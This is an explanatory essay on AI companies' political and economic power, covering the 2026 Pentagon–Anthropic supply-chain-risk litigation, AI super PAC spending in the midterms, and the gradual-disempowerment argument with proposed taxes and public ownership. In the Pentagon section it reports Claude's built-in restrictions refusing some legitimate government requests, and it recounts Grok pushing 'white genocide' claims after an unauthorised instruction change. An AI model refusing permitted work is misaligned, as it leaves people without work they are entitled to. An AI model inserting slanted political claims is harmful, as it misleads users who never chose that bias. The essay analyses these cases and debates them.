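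Splitting up a company is the most thorough remedy for a conflict of interest. An independent AdX would have no reason to favour Google's ad server, and a cloud company that sold no models would have no reason to make rival developers wait longer for chips. But separating a cloud business from its models would also lose the savings from combining them. American courts have been unwilling to order break-ups. According to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, the two federal antitrust agencies have now failed in all three of their attempts to break up major technology companies.

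Making cloud companies sell their minority stakes in AI developers would be a smaller step. In the search case, the Justice Department at first wanted Google to sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic. Anthropic objected that this would make it harder to raise money, and the department dropped the demand in March 2025. If the main worry is that investors will misuse a developer's plans, regulators could address it by banning investors from sharing those plans with their own model teams. This would preserve the developer's funding, but regulators would need access to internal records to enforce the ban.

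## The Pentagon and Anthropic: political power between governments and AI suppliers

Governments both regulate AI developers and buy from them. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about what the US military could do with Claude. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that, according to Anthropic, the government had never publicly applied to an American company. Anthropic challenged the decision under two laws, and has so far won one case and lost the other.

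### From contract terms to a ban

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude might choose a target and launch a strike by itself.

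That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic also believed that existing law did not anticipate how much surveillance AI makes possible.

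On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Claude as dangerous and the second as essential.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. A day later Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Amodei, emailed him that he thought they were "very close" on their latest draft contract.

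### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth used two laws that define a supply-chain risk differently. The older law concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The newer one, from 2018, covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" how it works. Congress assigned challenges under the 2018 law to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to bring its challenges in two courts.

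The California court suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair chance to respond. It also found that Anthropic did not fit the older law's definition, and that this law did not allow Hegseth to bar contractors from all dealings with the company. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

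On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the older law but considered the 2018 law broader, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The courts disagree about why the government acted, though both accepted that the US constitution protects Anthropic's public arguments about AI safety. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who pointed out that Anthropic had made such arguments for years without punishment and that the Pentagon acted only when the company refused a contract term. But the California court noted that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's restrictions for two years, and that it first raised the idea of a supply-chain risk after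 the dispute became public.

The timing doesn't show whether the Pentagon designated Anthropic for refusing the contract term or for speaking publicly, because Amodei's final refusal was also a public statement. Michael's memo justifying the designation is better evidence. Its reasons include both Anthropic's insistence on its terms and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Speech therefore very likely played a part, though the Pentagon might have excluded a quieter company too. A good test would be whether the Pentagon also excluded a supplier that refused the same term in private.

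On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree because it had reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). In the California case, Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

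### A supplier's influence over the next model

Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it cannot view, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government did not rebut this evidence and has since largely abandoned Michael's argument.

The appeals court's majority relied on a slower kind of control, which Anthropic exercises through new versions of Claude. A developer cannot patch a model like Claude as it would ordinary software, so it trains a new model to replace the old one. Anthropic shapes how each new version behaves, and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". If the next Claude refused a certain military task, the Pentagon would have to choose between that model and an outdated one. In the majority's view, the definition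 "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so Anthropic's good intentions made no difference.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas wrote that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once kept it from doing tasks for government users. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Katsas also cited an incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an overseas operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

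These incidents are weak evidence that Anthropic would let the military down. Michael's account of a December 2025 meeting is more troubling. He said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon that it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. An officer who needed an exception during an attack might not have time to call.

The Pentagon already tests each new version before using it, which gives it some protection, but tests can miss rare refusals. If a model refuses one in 10,000 requests of a certain kind, a test with 1,000 such requests has about a 90 per cent chance of finding no refusals. This is true of any developer's model, however, and the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in itself than other AI models.

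The majority's reasoning could apply to every leading AI developer, since all of them train their models to refuse some requests. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought that "manipulate" in the 2018 law should cover only subversive and deceptive acts, not restrictions that a supplier openly states and enforces. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

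### Veto or punishment

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The best argument on his side is that voters can remove a president who misuses the military but not Anthropic's directors. The company's governance makes removing them difficult even for its investors. A supplier also knows less than a commander about what an operation requires. The fear that a supplier might withhold something in wartime is reasonable. In 2022, by his own account, Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite internet service for an attack near Crimea.

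A supplier's terms amount to a veto only if the customer has no other supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors. Google, OpenAI and Musk's AI company had won agreements in 2025 with the same $200 million ceiling as Anthropic's, and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon switch. Anthropic's refusal therefore delayed the military and perhaps left it with a somewhat worse model. Suppliers' terms would restrict the government much more if only one company had a good enough model, or if all the leading companies set the same limits.

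Anthropic's best argument is that refusing to buy from a company is different from punishing it. Its lawyer told the appeals court that the government could simply decline to buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Hegseth's announcement went much further. Under its wording, a company that sewed uniforms for the army could not have used Claude to answer its customers' emails. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment without prior findings. A company that expects such treatment may accept terms it considers dangerous, or keep quiet about them.

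The government's argument justifies choosing another supplier. It also gives some support to keeping Claude out of systems that contractors build for the military, because Anthropic's limits could still affect the military through those systems. It does not justify the ban on unrelated business. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the government's lawyer defended the designation by citing a "very real prospect of new red lines", but new limits on military use would not affect unrelated work such as the uniform maker's emails.

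Neither side answers Amodei's point that surveillance law may be out of date. If Congress passed clear rules on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, less would depend on a contract between one company and one department.

### What the dispute cost each side

The $200 million agreement was worth little more than a day of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The government's power over Anthropic came mostly from its ability to frighten the company's other customers. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the full measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026.

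Losses on that scale have not appeared in Anthropic's accounts, and its revenue in the third quarter was more than three times that of the first. This suggests that a company with so many other customers can bear losing most federal defence work. The effect the full ban would have had is less clear, because the California court suspended it after less than a month. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the designation under the 2018 law and described the harm as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as MeriTalk reported.

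The September ruling could still make the losses worse. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. That may be easier than proving that no employee used Claude on a defence project. Anthropic also warned investors about the dispute in its prospectus, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). It warned them too of "political backlash" over its position on AI safety, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

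It is unclear how much revenue rivals gained. OpenAI won a Pentagon deal within hours of the ban. Amodei criticised the deal as "safety theater" in an internal memo, then later apologised for the memo's tone. Anthropic said it would keep supplying its models to the military in the meantime.

The government needed Anthropic too. Hegseth told contractors to stop working with the company immediately but expected it to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. In April Anthropic began offering Mythos, a model unusually capable in cybersecurity, to selected organisations. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency and NASA started using it that month, and Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on it. Anthropic seems to have gained more influence from having a model the government wanted than from its contract terms.

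### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors also try to influence who governs. In the United States they do this largely through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot give money to candidates.

The best-known AI super PAC, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, mainly from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supports a single set of light national rules in place of stricter state laws. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta planned to spend about $65 million, mostly on state elections. These companies don't form a single lobby, but each may gain from the rules it prefers. For example, a safety law that Anthropic already complies with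 would add more to its rivals' costs than to its own.

Terpstra (2026) reported in *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* that AI groups had spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2026 elections by late September. White (2026) put the final total for AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together at $250 million in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. The AI industry could easily afford to spend far more.

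By the morning after the November election, the super PACs' side had lost nine of the 12 competitive races with a declared winner. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that their largest general-election bet failed in that state and that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", though as an opponent it had an interest in saying so.

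The super PACs can still claim a good record because most of the races they entered were for safe seats. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, observed that they won all of these. For example, a group that backs 40 certain winners and wins three of 12 close races can advertise a success rate of 83 per cent.

The money may have had an effect despite these losses. Democrats won control of Congress, and anger about data centres contributed to their victories, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). A Republican who lost by two points might have lost by four without the advertisements. But the industry's support may also have hurt some candidates. Shortly before the election, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that AI super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash among voters of both parties.

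### From spending to policy

Donors may want to influence how members of Congress act, rather than change who wins. A member with a safe seat may be more willing to meet representatives of an industry that supported them. Another may decide not to sponsor a bill after seeing a colleague face $5 million of hostile advertising. Election results would not show this influence. To detect it, researchers could compare how voting on AI changed after the spending among members it affected and among similar members it did not.

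Companies also lobby the government directly. In 2024 Meta, an advertising company, reported spending about $24 million on federal lobbying, compared with $1.8 million for OpenAI and $0.7 million for Anthropic. These figures predate most of the growth in business AI sales, and Meta's total covers all its interests, including privacy and children's safety.

In the best-known test of AI lobbying, large technology companies pressed Congress in 2025 to block state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the proposal from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which gave the industry part of what it wanted. But Trump and his advisers already disliked those laws, so the order does not prove that lobbying worked.

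### Attention and supply as political tools

Advertising platforms have a political tool that Anthropic lacks, because they choose what billions of people see. Even a tiny effect on each person can be large in total. On the day of the 2010 US elections, Facebook showed about 60 million users a reminder to vote, with pictures of friends who had already voted. *A 61-Million-Person Experiment in Social Influence and Political Mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) estimated that the reminder produced about 340,000 extra votes. If Facebook had shown it only to supporters of one party, it might have changed the result of a close election, and few people would have known.

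It seems much harder to change people's opinions. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones for a random group of users during the 2020 election. After three months, the users' political attitudes had not changed significantly. But the experiment tested only one change to the feed, and a company that deliberately promoted one candidate might have more effect.

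A business supplier can instead refuse access, raise prices or forbid certain uses. These measures directly affect far fewer people, but they can stop an organisation from doing something altogether. They are also easier to notice. The Pentagon knew which uses Anthropic prohibited, and it could object, negotiate and find another supplier, while someone whose feed contains fewer posts about one candidate will probably never find out. But a customer that has built its work around one model may be unable to leave as quickly as an Instagram user can.

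The two kinds of power can overlap. If news apps, search tools and government help lines all ran on one model, a bias in how it described politics would reach people who never chose to use it. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Musk's AI company, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. Users noticed at once, but a subtler change in a model that businesses use could last much longer. Google and OpenAI are the most likely to have both kinds of power, because they sell models to businesses and also answer the public's questions directly.

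So far, the evidence that governments have power over AI suppliers is much stronger than the evidence for the reverse. Trump and Hegseth removed Claude from federal agencies within days, and a court had to stop them from cutting Anthropic off from defence contractors altogether. Anthropic kept its two limits but could not make the Pentagon accept them. The claim that AI companies hold a veto would be much more convincing if the government gave up a lawful programme because every capable supplier refused to take part.

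## Does AI paid for by businesses weaken ordinary people's bargaining power?

The Pentagon had power over Anthropic because it could frighten the company's other customers. Ordinary people can't do that, but firms want their attention, money and work, and governments want their taxes. They have bargaining power as long as someone would lose by ignoring them. One argument holds that the growth of business AI makes them easier to ignore:

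1. Firms attend most to whoever pays them.
2. A firm that sells advertising needs a large audience with money to spend.
3. A firm that sells AI to businesses does not need that audience directly.
4. Much of the value of business AI comes from doing work that people used to do for pay.
5. As business AI grows, ordinary people therefore lose influence as users, workers and taxpayers.

Part of this argument comes from a 2025 work by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, which describes an "intelligence curse". The name refers to the resource curse, in which states that live on oil often neglect their citizens. Drago and Laine argue that governments build schools and firms pay good salaries largely because productive people bring in taxes and profits. If AI brought in that money instead, both would have less reason to invest in people.

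*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that replacing human labour with AI would weaken people's control over the economy and the state, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. It would weaken both the control people exert deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and the control they have without trying, because the economy and the state cannot function without their labour.

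Neither work's argument depends on the economics of advertising. The two premises about advertising and business sales, and the claim about users, are a reconstruction that links these arguments to the change in how technology firms earn money.

### What an audience can demand

OpenAI's memo on revenue means that free users may wait longer for new tools, which supports the claim that firms attend to whoever pays them. But advertisers are the ones who pay an advertising-funded firm, so the same claim implies that its users never had much say. Users' influence comes from their ability to leave. Meta earns about $55 a year from each daily user, so it loses roughly that much when one person leaves. Many users would have to leave together to have a large effect. If a tenth of them did, Meta would lose nearly $20 billion a year.

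Few people want to leave a social network on their own. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Bursztyn and colleagues found that American students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while their fellow students stayed, but would have paid $28 to have everyone leave, themselves included. Such users are valuable to the platform but poorly placed to bargain with it.

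Advertisers also care much less about some people than others. In the speech *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, Barr (2026), a governor of the US central bank, noted that the highest-earning fifth of American households receive 52 per cent of all income and the lowest-earning fifth 3 per cent. If the lowest-earning fifth lost half their income, total household income would fall by only 1.5 per cent, so most advertisers would hardly notice.

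Some people would be glad to see advertising lose importance, because it rewards firms for tracking people and holding their attention. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks. Participants gained about an hour a day, felt slightly happier and became less politically polarised, though they knew less about the news. A firm that sells AI to businesses has less reason to keep people looking at screens.

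But free services are also very valuable to their users. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being*, estimated that the median American would want about $17,500 a year to give up all search engines. The choices about search engines were hypothetical, so the exact figure is unreliable, but people would clearly lose a lot if these services disappeared or became expensive.

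There is little sign so far that people are losing influence as users, and this claim is for now the weakest part of the argument. Google and Meta earn more from advertising every year, so they need their audiences as much as before. Some large firms now sell AI to businesses and can do without a mass audience, but they have not yet displaced the firms that depend on one.

### Whether businesses still need consumers

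Most of an AI developer's customers depend on consumers, even if the developer itself may not depend on them directly. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the US economy. If households lost much of their income, shops and banks would sell less and have less to spend on AI.

Businesses need customers who earn wages, which is a good objection to the idea that business AI could soon thrive while most people became poor. But it doesn't give any single firm a reason to keep its workers. Suppose a supermarket chain replaces an office worker who earns $50,000 a year with AI that costs $15,000. The worker used to spend $3,000 a year in its shops, and the chain made $600 from that. Even if the worker never shops there again, the chain is $34,400 a year better off. Each supermarket therefore gains by cutting its own wage bill, even though supermarkets as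 a group depend on people having wages.

Spending could also shift towards richer people, governments and other businesses. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but direct a shrinking part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. The data-centre boom slightly resembles relative disempowerment, since so much new spending goes to machines. But its investors expect to recover their money from customers, many of whom sell to households.

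*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption while people lose power. The criticism has some force, because people who are losing their jobs may resist. Anger about data centres already played a part in the 2026 US elections, and a government that blocked new data centres would slow both technological progress and the loss of power.

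### Replacing work or adding to it

Businesses pay for AI largely because it does work that would otherwise take an employee's time, but this does not necessarily mean fewer jobs. If AI halved the hours needed to write a program, the lower cost could lead businesses to order more programs. Programmers would work 25 per cent fewer hours in total if businesses ordered 50 per cent more programs, but 50 per cent more hours if businesses ordered three times as many. Barr gives the example of spreadsheets, which took over the simpler parts of accounting and made accountants more productive.

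Barr also describes an experiment in which professionals finished writing tasks 40 per cent faster with AI, and their work was 18 per cent better. The people who had done worst without AI improved the most. Results like these suggest that AI can narrow the gap between workers, but they don't show how many workers a firm will keep once each can do more. The participants were also still doing the job themselves, so the results don't show what happens when an agent does the whole job.

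Kulveit and colleagues think AI differs from earlier machines because it can increasingly decide what work to do as well as do it. A calculator took over arithmetic but left people to decide what to calculate. They add that workers and firms may stop investing in skills they expect AI to acquire, which would speed up the replacement of workers. Their argument depends on what future systems can do, so past experience with spreadsheets is only a partial guide.

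### How the gains are divided

Suppose a firm pays a worker $100 for a task that an AI supplier can do equally well at a cost of $30, including a normal return on what the supplier spent training the model. Replacing the worker leaves $70 for the firm, its customers and the AI supplier to divide.

How much the firm pays depends on competition between AI suppliers. If several have equally good models, the price falls towards $30. If only one has a model that can do the work, it can charge almost as much as the worker did, say $90.

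Competition between firms then settles how much of the saving reaches customers. If the firm's rivals can buy the same AI, it has to pass on everything it saves. A monopolist passes on less. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, its most profitable price is:

p = (a + c) / 2

Here c is the cost and a is the price at which nobody would buy. When the cost falls by $70, the price falls by $35. The table excludes extra sales from lower prices.

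| Competition between AI suppliers | Competition between firms | Price of the AI | Customers gain | Firm gains | AI supplier gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | $30 | $70 | $0 | $0 |
| Strong | Weak | $30 | $35 | $35 | $0 |
| Weak | Strong | $90 | $10 | $0 | $60 |
| Weak | Weak | $90 | $5 | $5 | $60 |

Whether cheap AI passes most of its gains to buyers therefore depends on competition in two markets. Today, competition between suppliers is probably fairly strong for routine work and fairly weak for the hardest tasks.

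The worker loses $100 in pay in every case. If the worker finds another job that pays $80, the net loss is $20, and the other people gain $70 between them. If there is no other job, the worker loses more than everyone else gains, so lower prices could not make up for the loss even if the worker received the whole benefit. Cheap AI is good for people in general as long as most of those it replaces find reasonably paid work, which the more pessimistic authors doubt will happen.

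### Labour's share of income and AI job losses

In the United States, workers' pay and benefits made up 53.0 per cent of the output of nonfarm businesses in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). This was the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Most of the fall came before businesses used much AI, so it is not strong evidence that AI weakens people's bargaining power. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the share was 66.2 per cent at the end of 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010. *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Barr dated the start of the decline to 2001.

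The early decline also complicates the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that labour's share has stayed close to 60 per cent for over a century. Their measure covers the whole economy. On the narrower measure, labour's share fell considerably without AI, so a further fall would not by itself show that AI was responsible.

Workers' pay can grow even as their share of output shrinks, just as Google's advertising has brought in more money while its share has fallen. Over the year to the third quarter, hourly pay rose 1.0 per cent after inflation while output per hour rose 2.1 per cent, so workers on average are getting a smaller share of a growing total. In the terms of *Gradual Disempowerment*, this is at most a relative loss.

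Productivity figures do not yet show a clear effect of AI either. Output per hour has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since late 2019, the same as the average since 1947. Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the recent productivity gains predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*).

As of July 2026, Barr saw little evidence that AI had displaced workers across the economy, but some evidence that it had made certain jobs harder for young people to enter. Harder entry could be an early sign of wider replacement, because a firm can stop hiring beginners long before it dismisses experienced staff. It could also reflect a weak market for new graduates. Falling employment and pay in the jobs that use AI most, at firms whose output was still growing, would be a much more convincing sign.

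In a Federal Reserve survey that Barr cites, 43 per cent of workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, compared with 10 per cent of those with no more than a high-school education. Some jobs may have less use for AI, so the gap does not show that cost kept people from using it. But Ramp's data showed that firms' spending per employee also differs enormously. If the best models make people much more productive, workers at the firms that spend the most on AI will gain an advantage that a free chatbot cannot provide.

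### Citizens as taxpayers

About three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026). Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, personal income taxes and social security contributions each supply roughly a quarter of revenue, the think tank ITIF reports in *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026). Governments would therefore have a serious revenue problem if AI replaced much paid work.

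In the $100 example, suppose the worker and the employer together paid $25 in tax on the wages. If the firm keeps the $70 as profit, the 21 per cent federal tax on company profits brings in $14.70. If competition forces the firm to pass the $70 on to customers, the government gets nothing from it directly, though customers may spend the money on something else that it taxes. The outcome that is best for consumers could therefore be the worst for public revenue, at least at first.

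A government can tax AI companies instead, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state that gets most of its revenue from AI profits has less need of its citizens' work and cooperation, so it may do less to represent them. Taxation is therefore an awkward answer to their argument, because it replaces the lost revenue but makes the state more dependent on AI firms.

Oil states show that such neglect is possible but not inevitable. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two long-lived autocracies with similar resource income per person. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt spend more on welfare. Norway, a stable democracy before it found oil, has shared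 its wealth widely.

People can therefore have bargaining power that does not depend on what they produce. Someone who pays no income tax still has a vote, and in 2026 voters rejected most of the candidates whom AI-funded groups backed in close races. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that economic power also shapes laws and public opinion, so the vote may become less effective over time. One election can't settle whether that will happen, but this one shows that the process is not far advanced in the United States.

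### Comparing the proposed responses

Most proposals deal with one part of the argument and leave the rest alone.

| Response | What it addresses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on AI use | Lost tax revenue and, slightly, the replacement of workers | The state's dependence on AI firms |
| Tax on exceptional profits | Gains that an AI supplier keeps because it lacks competitors | Lost wages, unless the government spends the money on workers |
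| Public AI service | Users' dependence on firms that other people pay | Lost wages and tax revenue |
| Shared ownership | The concentration of AI profits among existing owners | Who controls the shares |

Three Democrats introduced a bill in the US House of Representatives in 2026 that would tax AI use. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), large AI companies would owe the larger of a percentage of the value of their tokens and a percentage of their AI revenue. The rates would be 2 and 3 per cent respectively when unemployment was 5 per cent or less, and would rise with unemployment. The money would pay for jobs in areas such as construction and child care.

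Linking the tax to unemployment is sensible because it raises more money when workers need it. But the starting rates would raise very little. Menlo Ventures estimates that businesses spend $177 billion on deployed AI, so a 3 per cent tax would raise $5.3 billion, about 0.1 per cent of federal revenue. The tax also wouldn't save many jobs, because $30 of AI would still cost only $30.90, compared with $100 for the human alternative. It could save jobs where the two costs are almost equal.

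Bill Gates, who has called for taxes on tokens and robots, says the present system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines". He has a point, since an American employer pays a 7.65 per cent payroll tax on most wages and no equivalent tax on tokens. In a technical companion paper, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) acknowledge that taxes like those Gates proposes could encourage firms to develop AI that helps workers instead of replacing them, but they expect the taxes to stop having this effect once human labour has lost most of its value.

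Korinek and Lockwood nevertheless want token taxes to fall on consumers and exempt businesses. (Korinek has an unpaid advisory role at Anthropic, which had no input into the analysis.) They worry that a tax on business use builds up at each stage of production. If an application company pays $60 for tokens and charges its client $90, a 3 per cent tax on both sales comes to $4.50. A single firm that both produced the tokens and served the client would owe $2.70, so the tax would favour vertical integration. The House bill also covers some transactions between affiliated companies, which might reduce this advantage.

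However, the exemption would leave out the roughly three-quarters or more of Anthropic's revenue that comes from organisations. Korinek and Lockwood would make up for this with general consumption taxes, which apply to the value of business AI when people buy the goods it helped to make. These taxes take a larger share of poorer households' income unless the government designs them carefully or returns some of the money.

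Taxes on exceptional profits fit the bargaining-power argument better. If a supplier with no competitors charges $90 for work that costs it $30, the government could take half of the extra $60, and $90 would still be the most profitable price. But such a profit is hard to tell from a fair reward for risky research. The tax would also raise little from AI developers at present, since both Anthropic and OpenAI made operating losses in their latest quarters, though it would raise far more from Nvidia.

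Korinek and Lockwood also consider a distant future in which AI systems run companies themselves and reinvest almost everything they earn. Taxes on wages and consumption would then miss most of the economy, so the government would have to take part of the AI systems' capital each year, weighing revenue now against growth later. In one of their examples, this capital earns 20 per cent a year and the best share to take is about 11 per cent. A society that cared less about the future would take more.

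A public AI service would give everyone access without advertising, which OpenAI presents as the way to fund free use. It could be cheap. At $0.13 per million tokens, the average price businesses pay for open-weight models, 5 million tokens a month would cost $7.80 per person a year, or about $2 billion a year for all American adults. That would cover ordinary questions but not long work by the best agents. People would have to trust the government with their conversations, unless it instead gave them credit to spend with a provider of their choice.

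Shared ownership is the most far-reaching option, because it would give people a claim on AI income that does not depend on their work. By Barr's figures, the poorest half of American households own less than 3 per cent of the country's wealth, so few of them gain much when AI shares rise. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders would transfer half the shares of AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales to a public fund. OpenAI has also proposed a public wealth fund, and President Trump has spoken of giving the public a stake. Anthropic's Amodei has suggested taxes that could pay for a basic income, or investment accounts for everyone.

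Korinek and Lockwood compare public shareholdings to insurance, because the shares pay little if AI falls short of expectations and a lot if it transforms the economy. The shares also pay most when competition between suppliers is weak. In the $100 example, citizens who owned half of a supplier without competitors would receive $30 of its $60 gain. If suppliers competed strongly, the shares would earn little extra, but people would already have benefited from lower prices.

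Sanders estimated that his fund would initially pay each person about $1,000 a year, which looks optimistic. Paying that to 340 million people would take $340 billion a year. The bill limits annual spending to 5 per cent of the shares' value, so the fund would need $6.8 trillion of shares. It could not sell them and would have to rely on dividends. If the tax covered Nvidia and the fund received half of what the company returns to shareholders, it would collect about $165 a person per year at the latest quarter's rate.

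Sanders also wants the public to be able to stop harmful uses of AI through its votes as a shareholder. At Anthropic, half of the ordinary shares would not outvote the founders unless the law overrode their special share. The president would choose the fund's seven board members, subject to Senate approval. A president who wanted to punish an AI company, as Trump did in the Pentagon dispute, could then also do so from inside the company.
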